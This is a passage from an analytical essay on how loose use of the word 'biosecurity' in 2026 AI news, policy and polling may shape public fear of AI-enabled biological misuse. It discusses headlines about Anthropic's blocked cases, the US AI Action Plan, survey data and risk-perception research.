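A careful article can also have a misleading headline. The text of Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) explains that Anthropic does not claim the researchers intended to make weapons. It also distinguishes them from novices more clearly than most of the coverage did, by noting that they already had expertise, materials and laboratories. None of this is in the headline, which says a "bioweapon threat" was exposed. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI* puts "Iran-linked cases" alongside the biological ones, although the text makes clear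 that the Iranian cases were separate and involved propaganda, surveillance and research on US naval forces.

Two other warnings in the same week added to the confusion. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and a senior colleague put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. That figure was not an estimate of the danger from chikungunya grants. Both Fox stories mention these warnings. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, an Axios article (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), begins with them too, although it also quotes Anthropic's sentence about imminence, which many readers needed to see.

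Gounder's subtitle, that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats", is misleading in the other direction because it makes the safeguards seem more effective than they were. Anthropic's filters stopped the original chikungunya request and kept the bird flu researcher on weak models. In the other three cases, Claude mostly did what the scientists asked until Anthropic found and banned the accounts.

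Gounder's article is otherwise one of the more careful accounts and gives Koblentz's doubts plenty of space, but it reverses the aim of the orthopoxvirus proposal. According to Anthropic, the researcher planned to remove a gene that disables an immune defence and confirm that this made the virus weaker in mice. Gounder writes that the researcher wanted to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences. The mistake is easy to make, because Anthropic's own summary calls the proposal an "immune-evasion" application, and knowing what a gene does could also help someone strengthen a virus.

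### What the US AI Action Plan calls biosecurity

White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a section called "Invest in Biosecurity". It is the last one in the plan, which has more than 90 policy goals by the count of R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises the section's three provisions (Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*):

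- Institutions that receive federal research money must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government must enforce this.
- The White House science office will bring government and industry together to set up data sharing between suppliers, so that they can spot fraudulent or malicious customers.
- The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will work with security agencies and researchers to build and update tests of AI models for national security risks.

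All three are about deliberate misuse, though such safeguards may occasionally prevent an accident too. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' Harvard report on biological threats has separate chapters on prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), readiness and response, and resilience, and everything in the plan's biosecurity section belongs under prevention.

| Part of the wider field | In the plan's biosecurity section? |
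|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders and customers | Yes |
| Testing AI models for dangerous abilities | Yes |
| Safety and security in laboratories | No |
| Detecting outbreaks | No |
| Working out who caused an outbreak | No |
| Vaccines, treatments and hospital readiness | No |
| Pests and diseases on farms | No |

Elsewhere, the plan calls for standards for the biological data used to train AI models, and for officials to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. Hopkins would make exceptions for data on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. She also wants CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-level dangers, because nobody could test a model for every way it might contribute to an accident or an attack.

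The section passes the test because all three provisions would still fit if its heading read "Invest in preventing the deliberate misuse of biology". It would also be unfair to criticise a plan for AI for leaving out invasive species such as fire ants. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* has a clearer title because it names the danger.

The plan's investment in biosecurity would not by itself show that Americans are now safer from pandemics. In 2025 the administration also laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's staff, which, according to Transformer, greatly reduced the government's capacity to fund medical research and respond to outbreaks. Protection against misuse could have improved while protection against flu got worse. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential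 AI threats*, avoids this problem by naming the threats. The article's summary adds that the same administration had earlier cut the departments responsible for such work.

### Deaths from natural epidemics

Transformer's article on AI and biological risk begins with the smallpox epidemic that killed millions of Aztecs. It then describes how a British commander, Jeffery Amherst, plotted in 1763 to use contaminated blankets to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred Native Americans died in Ohio Country that year, but nobody knows how many caught the disease from the blankets.

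In the Aztec epidemic, a virus that Europeans brought with them spread among people who had no immunity to it. It was not an attack. The article calls humanity's deadliest mass murders "mostly" incidental, which is strange because murder requires intent. A reader could get the impression that biological attacks have already killed millions of people.

The article doesn't argue this, though. It soon describes successful attacks as "exceedingly rare", and later says that the deadliest one in modern US history killed five people. The article as a whole passes the test, but someone who stopped after the second paragraph would have a very poor idea of the evidence.

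Death tolls from natural epidemics do have some value as evidence about AI. They show that a pathogen can kill millions of people, so nobody can dismiss such an attack as biologically impossible. They don't show how likely an attack is, and an estimate of the risk needs both numbers:

*expected deaths per year = chance of an attack in a year × deaths if it happens*

Suppose a smallpox attack would kill five million people, the lower estimate of the disease's toll among the Aztecs. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year if the annual chance of an attack is one in 1,000, but only five if it is one in a million. The history of smallpox doesn't show which chance is closer to the truth. It is also an uncertain guide to how many people an attack would kill, because there is now a vaccine that the Aztecs didn't have, although most people under 45 have never received it.

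Richard Moulange supplies the missing premise in an interview with 80,000 Hours. "We can do worse than nature," he says, pointing out that engineers make materials much stronger than any natural ones. Stating the premise is better than leaving it implicit, because people can then dispute it. One reason to doubt the comparison is that nobody can run repeated trials of how a new virus spreads among people, the way engineers can repeatedly test steel beams until they break.

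Moulange's example is also about a state. He worries that AI could help "even the Russian Federation" build things worse than anyone has ever seen. That doesn't support the claim that a novice could do the same. An argument that combined a terrorist's aims, a state laboratory's skill and the death toll the Aztecs suffered would describe an attacker who may not exist.

### Defences that work against any virus

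The same confusion can make AI seem less dangerous than it is:

1. Disease surveillance, clean air and good hospitals protect people from biological threats.
2. These defences work whether or not anyone used AI.
3. So AI adds little to biological threats.

The premises are roughly true, but "biological threats" changes meaning between the first premise and the conclusion. In the premise it means outbreaks that have already started, and in the conclusion it means the chance that an outbreak will start. A smoke alarm works equally well whether a candle or an arsonist started the fire, which is a good reason to buy one but not evidence of how many arsonists there are.

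In the earlier formula, better public health mostly reduces the number of deaths if an attack happens, while AI might increase the chance that it happens. The example assumed a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills five million people. Suppose better defences halve the deaths and AI triples the chance. The expected toll then rises from 5,000 to 7,500 deaths a year, when without AI it would have fallen to 2,500.

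A version of this argument is sound, because strong defences make extra attacks less harmful. If defences prevented 99% of the deaths, the same tripling would add only 100 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000. But anyone who relies on this has to show that such defences exist, which staff cuts at the health department make harder in the United States. Most of these defences also work much less well against toxins, which featured in two of Anthropic's cases.

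Manheim comes close to the first premise when he tells Transformer that most of the steps needed to reduce biological risk have "nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agrees, because she thinks money would do the most good if it were spent on closing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefence. Neither concludes that AI adds little risk. Manheim also suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of AI models' training data, even though this would make the models less useful for some research. He would be unlikely to accept that loss if he thought the danger was trivial.

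Claus Wilke, who doubts that AI-designed viruses will kill millions in the next few decades, also keeps the meaning of "biological threat" the same throughout his argument. He recommends public health measures, but his doubts about AI come from how hard viruses are to design. His argument may still be wrong for other reasons.

Kaelber handles the point best. He prioritises the ability to stop known viruses because he thinks the near-term threat from AI is similar to the threat from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, but he also wants some defences aimed specifically at AI. He is careful about which AI he means. He thinks slowing the development of the most advanced models, or strengthening their safeguards, would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because chatbots are not the most important tools for designing proteins and viruses.

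### Raj Panjabi's three triggers

Raj Panjabi's October 2026 article in Fortune is a harder case, because Panjabi moves between natural disease and AI on purpose. His responsibilities as a White House official matched the broad sense of biosecurity. In 2023 his team was reviewing plans for a flu pandemic when it learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately.

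Panjabi told him to wait. The team had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person spread as the sign of an emergency. It worked with health officials to compare records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years, and found no unusual increase in cases.

He then applies this approach to "AI biosecurity", by which he means protection against AI-enabled biological misuse. He proposes three triggers, each with a response to agree on in advance.

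| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent experts try to get dangerous help from models before their release |
| An order for a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, or an attempt to use one in an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
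| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | More screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of DNA synthesis machines |

Panjabi's argument passes the test. He uses the Cambodian deaths to show why officials should agree on triggers before a crisis, not as evidence that AI is dangerous. This lesson applies equally to natural and deliberate outbreaks. His triggers also specify with unusual precision who gets help and with what. He says an AI system answering a dangerous question would not be enough to set one off.

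A few of his sentences are weaker. In one, he mentions a voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies on controlling "risks including biosecurity", which uses the word for the danger instead of the protection against it. None of the word's meanings makes sense in that phrase, so most readers will work out what he meant.

Panjabi also returns to bird flu when he discusses Anthropic's cases. He explains that H5N1 does not yet spread efficiently between people, then writes that someone "was asking an AI model how it gets crossed", where "it" is the line between a few infections and a pandemic. Scientists who want to recognise a dangerous strain early have to ask much the same question. Panjabi describes the subject of the research accurately, but he leaves out that Anthropic didn't accuse the researcher of intending harm and judged most of Claude's help to be clerical. The quoted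 sentence sounds more sinister than the evidence justifies because it follows the story of the dead girl.

The word "line" causes the most confusion. Panjabi reports Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks, and agrees that "a line was crossed". Gates was most concerned about whether AI could design a weapon capable of killing millions, but no published experiment has shown this. If the line is a company's own threshold for helping people with basic training, Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed it, partly as a precaution. Panjabi's triggers would make the claim much easier to check. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear evidence that the first had been met, but it tested models from 2025, not the ones Gates was talking about.

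## Does loose wording make the public more afraid?

Loose talk about "biosecurity" could be making the public more afraid of AI than the evidence warrants. For that to be happening, four things would have to be true:

1. People meet the word in news about AI.
2. They think the whole field is about engineered pandemics.
3. They are more afraid than the evidence warrants.
4. The wording causes the extra fear.

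People sometimes see the word "biosecurity" in AI news, but there is little evidence about what they think it means. Pollsters have mostly asked about other fears. Words such as "bioweapon" and "supervirus" seem more likely to frighten people than "biosecurity".

### Where people meet the word

Some AI news puts "biosecurity" next to frightening material. Bettelheim and Owens wrote about how hard it is to build "biosecurity guardrails" for unpredictable AI systems, and Axios illustrated their article with a biohazard image. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists filed Guerra's article, which had a headline about "AI-enabled bioweapons", under "Biosecurity".

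The loosest example comes from the podcast High Signal. Its host introduced an interview with the economist Noah Smith by promising to discuss "darker risks", ranging "from biosecurity to what he calls a vibe-coded super virus". The host was listing biosecurity as a risk, although the word means protection against harm. A listener who had never heard the word could reasonably conclude that biosecurity was something to be afraid of.

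Most general news uses stronger words than "biosecurity". Headlines about Anthropic's five cases mostly said "biological weapons" or "bioweapon". The news site Semafor ran the headline *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026). Someone who follows AI only through such stories may seldom see the word "biosecurity".

Readers of specialist publications see the word "biosecurity" more often than the general public does, but they are also more likely to know what it means. *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (Marrogi, 2026), an opinion piece, uses the word for measures against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which is close to its security sense. The frightening part of the title is the suggestion that these measures are only for show.

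### What people think it covers

The claim is hard to reconcile with a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for responsible AI. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports the results, which come from about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. According to one reader, respondents expected AI to do more good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" over the next five years than in any other area, and they considered that area less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI itself.

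Respondents chose this as the area where AI would help most, which suggests they didn't think biosecurity was all about engineered pandemics that AI was making more likely. But the result can't show how they would react to "biosecurity" on its own, because the phrase also included "pandemic prevention". Respondents may have passed over the unfamiliar word and answered about pandemic prevention, which many would have connected with COVID-19 and its vaccines. The survey also took place more than a year before Anthropic published its five cases, and opinions may have changed.

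It would be more useful to ask people what "biosecurity" means before mentioning AI or disease. Some would probably talk about airports or fingerprint scanners, and many would say they didn't know. If so, they don't think biosecurity is about engineered pandemics, but they could easily pick up that meaning from the next article they read.

### What the pollsters asked

One poll came close to asking about AI and biological weapons. The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 6 and 11, 2025, for the advocacy group Demand Progress. It asked whether they thought that, within a few years, AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave the examples of "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". According to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes,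 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

The 63% is not the share of Americans who fear an AI-made epidemic, because people could answer yes without fearing one. Someone who worried only about blackmail would have said yes. The question asked what "could" happen, so a virologist who put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at one in a million would also have said yes. Read literally, no was the stronger claim, because it ruled out the possibility entirely.

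Another question in the same poll shows how wording can influence answers. Respondents could choose between letting people sue AI companies over faulty recommendations and having Congress protect the companies from liability. Only the option protecting the companies included a weapons example, "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". That option got 20% support, while 59% preferred the right to sue. People might have favoured the right to sue anyway, but the example probably made protecting the companies less appealing.

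Pollsters asked about AI again in September and October 2026, after months of alarming news. The table draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which reports on an AP-NORC poll; and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), which covers Chapman University's annual survey of fears.

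| Poll of Americans | What it found |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| CBS News | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though people were hopeful about scientific advances |
| AP-NORC | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control |
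| Chapman | People feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism |

None of these findings is about disease. The closest result comes from another Quinnipiac University Poll question, in which 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own. The first concern includes someone using AI to start an epidemic, but it also includes a hacker using AI to shut down a power grid.

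The polls also followed prominent warnings that had little to do with biology. On September 9 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. His post soon had about 170 million views. If Americans were more afraid of AI by the end of the month, these warnings are a more likely reason than the word "biosecurity".

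A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same share as in March. AI-designed viruses and Anthropic's five cases had both been in the news since then. However, a question about daily life is a poor way to detect fear of a rare catastrophe.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment on which warnings about AI make people want to act. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, the 1,063 American participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about human extinction did worst.

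This test measured motivation rather than fear, and a message might terrify people yet leave them feeling that a petition would be useless. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Still, anyone who thinks that talk of AI and weapons easily rouses the public should be surprised that it motivated people less than talk of jobs did.

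### How much fear would be too much?

Anyone who claims that public fear exceeds the evidence has to say how much fear the evidence supports. GovAI's model of lone attackers is one benchmark. In Righetti's AI scenario, the central estimate was a 1% chance of a deliberate epidemic each year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%.

Suppose a pollster asked people for the same probability. An answer of 5% would be five times the central estimate but still well inside the range. An answer of 50% would be much harder to defend, though it might not be a real estimate. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people who say "50%" in surveys mean they have no idea.

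The evidence is also changing quickly. *AI biosecurity*, a December 2026 post by Smith and Naam, cites a Forecasting Research Institute study that asked experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2034, but AI had already done it by April 2025. The test was written, so the result doesn't mean that a novice can now make a virus. But if specialists are often slow to notice what AI can do, a member of the public who worries somewhat more than the published experiments justify may not be making a mistake.

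### Dread and small probabilities

People might be very afraid of an AI-assisted epidemic no matter how carefully journalists wrote about it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Many of the ratings were correlated, forming a quality Slovic called dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. College students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

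An engineered epidemic would surely score high on dread, whether the survey called it a biosecurity incident or a plague.

Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

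| What might happen | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid roughly what the odds implied to avoid losing money, but they paid only $3 more to avoid an almost certain shock than to avoid a very unlikely one. Someone who dreads an epidemic might likewise react about as strongly to a one-in-a-million chance as to a one-in-1,000 chance.

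Adding details to a description of an event can make the event seem more likely, even though each detail makes it less likely. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability, even though a California earthquake is only one of many ways such a flood could happen.

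A 1993 study of insurance by Eric Johnson and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of a single word. It reported that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against death from "any act of terrorism", but only $12.03 for insurance against death for "any reason", which includes terrorism. So one frightening word can affect people's judgement of a risk. But "biosecurity" is more like "aviation security" than "terrorism", and the words "aviation security" probably wouldn't have led many people to pay more.

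### After the anthrax letters

Research after the 2001 attacks also shows that people can greatly overestimate a danger. In November 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues surveyed 973 Americans, who on average put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about one in five. At that rate, more than 50 million Americans would have been hurt.

Lerner's team also ran an experiment within the survey, using news material and a writing task to make some people fearful and others angry. The fearful people estimated risks as higher and planned more precautions than the angry ones. This is evidence that coverage can change how dangerous the world seems, and that its effect depends on which emotion it provokes. A story about a foreign scientist evading Anthropic's controls might make some readers more angry than afraid.

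Robert Blendon and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adults about smallpox in late 2002, when the US government was preparing for a possible attack. About three in five said they would get vaccinated as a precaution. About 30% thought that someone in the United States had caught smallpox in the previous five years, although the disease had been extinct in nature since the 1970s. The word "smallpox" is precise, but that did not prevent this error. Many people knew little about the disease and were hearing a lot about it.

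### Vibe-coded superviruses

Noah Smith's August 2026 essay *Here's how we're all going to die* contains much of what this research predicts would frighten people. Its subtitle is "Spoiler: It's vibe-coded superviruses." Vibe coding is making software by telling an AI model what you want in ordinary language, often without checking the code it writes. Smith imagines a heartbroken 16-year-old doing the same with viruses in 2029, which kills about 90% of humanity within months.

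Smith uses the words "superviruses", "doomsday virus" and "bioterror" in his title, subtitle and opening, but not "biosecurity". If the essay scared readers, those words and the story of the teenager are the likely reasons. Replacing "biosecurity" with a more precise term in later coverage would not have made the essay less frightening.

The scenario is also much more detailed than a general warning. The teenager has to find a model without safeguards, the model has to design viruses that work, a laboratory has to make and ship them, they have to spread, and doctors have to fail to stop them in time. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance, an attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. But this only partly answers Smith, because many people could try, and a model good enough to help one of them could help them all.

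Smith gives AI-enabled bioterror about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction", but he doesn't say over what period. Unless he has a very long period in mind, his estimate is much more pessimistic than Righetti's AI scenario, in which a 1% annual chance of a deliberate epidemic would add up to about 26% over 30 years. Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and most of those would not change the world.

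Smith wants people to be afraid. He gives an offhand judgment that the risk is high and says "we're not freaking out nearly enough". The following month, the subtitle of his *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) began "We need to make skeptics properly scared." His readers' fear is intended rather than an accident of poor vocabulary, so someone who thinks he is wrong should dispute his estimate of the danger.

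By December, Smith had adopted the word. He and Naam call "AI biosecurity" the most pressing issue facing humanity, under a subtitle about "the scariest thing on Earth". A few paragraphs later, they say AI can also help improve biosecurity, by which they mean vaccines, early warning and cleaner air. So they use "biosecurity" for both a terrifying problem and the protection against it. Regular readers might come to find the word alarming, but only because Smith had already told them about the superviruses.

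### "Jargon abuse"

A different complaint about language appears in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026), which lists "jargon abuse" among the recurring problems of American policy. Both writers specialize in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. April Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years, and Al Mauroni is the policy analyst who objects to broad terms such as "biodefense".

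They think nightmare scenarios about AI have drawn attention away from real and present threats, and write that "just because a scenario is possible does not mean it is plausible." They point out that Russia is using the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, while the US government has closed or cut several of the offices with expertise in such weapons. With fewer experts, officials are more likely to listen to whoever tells the most dramatic story.

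Their examples of abused jargon do not include "biosecurity". They say "weapons of mass destruction" has lost its meaning now that officials apply it to fentanyl, and that people use "biological weapon" almost interchangeably with "biorisk" and "biothreat". Their article is also about policymakers and budgets, so it is not evidence about what frightens the public.

One of their examples even suggests the opposite, because the vague word makes weapons less prominent. The example is Mauroni's familiar complaint that defence money goes to natural outbreaks, which they blame this time on the word "biothreat".

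Arnold and Mauroni would like policy to rely more on records of what attackers have done. The University of Maryland has a database of attempts by terrorists and other groups to use unconventional weapons, but the government stopped funding it in 2024. They suggest technology companies could help pay for it. Better records would make estimates such as Righetti's less uncertain, but they would be less useful for judging a new technology, because there are no records yet of how often people misuse a model released last month. Arnold and Mauroni accept that the worries about AI "may be valid", but want a proper threat assessment before those worries displace older ones.

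### The gain-of-function comparison

The writer Mark Honigsbaum sees a parallel with the long argument over gain-of-function research. In *Regulate or die!* (2026), he says he can't judge whether the prophecies about AI are overblown. He thinks the biological risks are real but that hype is also a danger, and he quotes several scientists who are more dismissive.

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said that many of Anthropic's examples were "just basic research" with "scary-sounding names via the media". He also objected to companies deciding which research is too dangerous. Angela Rasmussen, another virologist, accused "AI people" of promoting "imaginary bioweapons" to distract from the safety of their own products and avoid regulation. Dario Amodei asked for regulation in the letter where he discussed the cases, which doesn't fit well with her accusation, although a company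 could welcome one kind of rule in the hope of avoiding another.

"Gain of function" is probably the best precedent for what might happen to "biosecurity". It began as a neutral description, but after years of argument about pandemics, many people now think it means something reckless, and US officials have to add "dangerous" in policy to specify the experiments they want to stop. A technical term can therefore become frightening by association. But some people consider gain-of-function research dangerous in itself, while "biosecurity" contains the word "security", which may make it harder to turn into a frightening term.

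Honigsbaum, whose article warns against hype, uses the word loosely too. He says that anyone who wanted to make a bioweapon would need "a state-of-the art biosecurity facility". He apparently means a high-containment laboratory, and containment is mainly a matter of biosafety. The loose wording is reassuring here, because he is explaining why an attack would be hard. He also writes that researchers in all five of Anthropic's cases had used Claude to modify viruses, but two of the cases mostly involved toxins. His description makes the cases sound worse than they were.

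### Does dismissal make people complacent?

Kaelber, the virologist who thinks Wilke is too relaxed about designed viruses, criticises both sides. He says talk of a civilisation-ending supervirus can justify extreme proposals such as bombing data centres, while confident dismissals leave people unprepared. He worries that a "less flashy middle path" will be overlooked. An editor choosing between "AI could kill us all" and "AI worries are nonsense" may well have little room for an article about improving the response to known viruses.

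Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked colleagues not to state casually that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. In remarks quoted by Smith and Naam, he argues that a scientist who can't see how to do it shouldn't assume that nobody can, especially since a cautious person who knew how would keep quiet. This is a good reason not to treat public silence as proof of safety. But the argument is hard to test, because people would also be silent if there were nothing to know.

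Only evidence can show whether dismissing the risk makes people complacent or whether alarm makes them too afraid. A fair test would measure both effects, for instance by showing people either Smith's essay or Wilke's reply and then asking whether they would support a law on DNA screening.

### When a mild word hides a danger

"Biosecurity" could also make people less afraid than they should be, because it sounds like something for officials to manage. If an AI company says its new model raises "biosecurity concerns", a reader may think of hospital hygiene or cleaning muddy boots, when the company means the model might help someone make a weapon. The Seismic result fits this possibility, since people apparently felt hopeful when they saw the words "biosecurity and pandemic prevention".

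Vox's *The doomsday threat we're ignoring* discusses the journalist Annie Jacobsen's view that biological war belongs near the top of the list of doomsday scenarios, though AI, climate change and nuclear war get most of the coverage. If she is right, the word "biosecurity" could make it harder to win support for defences because it sounds like routine administration.

However, people do not seem to need the word to support rules on AI in general. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A mild word might matter more for something like DNA screening, which few people know about and which affects suppliers most have never heard of.

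### An experiment that could settle it

Survey researchers could test the effect of the word "biosecurity" with a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns each person one wording. In a similar experiment on climate, published in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether they thought "global warming" or "climate change" was happening, with each person seeing only one of the terms. Among Republicans, 44% believed in "global warming" and 60% in "climate change". The wording made almost no difference among Democrats.

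An experiment on biosecurity wording would give everyone except a comparison group the same short, accurate news story about an AI company's safety tests, changing only the name of the problem.

| Version of the story | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| "AI and biosecurity" | The effect of the loose term |
| "AI-enabled biological misuse" | The effect of a precise term |
| "AI bioweapons" | The effect of an openly frightening term |
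| No story | How worried people were already |

Participants would first explain in their own words what the story was about, to show whether they took biosecurity to mean engineered pandemics. They would then say how worried they were and estimate the annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A scale from one in ten to less than one in 100,000 would suit such small probabilities better than whole percentages. The comparison group would answer the same questions about worry and probability.

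If people who read "biosecurity" worried more than people who read "AI-enabled biological misuse", the looser word would be increasing fear. If they worried less, it would be making the danger less apparent. If only "bioweapons" changed how worried readers were, editors who wanted to avoid needless alarm should focus more on that word.

The experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of worried people from 50% to 60%. For a rise from 50% to 55%, it would need nearly 1,600 per group, or over 6,000 in all. Demand Progress's sample of 2,000 would have been enough to detect a big effect but could easily have missed a small one.

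The researchers could also give half of each group a vivid story like Smith's, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the story. If the story of the teenager raised people's estimates tenfold and changing the word did nothing, more careful vocabulary would do little to calm anyone.

Trippenbach and colleagues have called for controlled studies that show people different framings of AI risk and measure how their attitudes and behaviour change. A single reading can't reproduce months of news coverage, so the researchers should question people again several weeks later. They could repeat the experiment in New Zealand, where people have heard the word "biosecurity" for years in connection with fruit and hornets. If "AI and biosecurity" worried Americans but not New Zealanders, the reason might be the news each group grew up with, although the two countries differ in many other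 ways.
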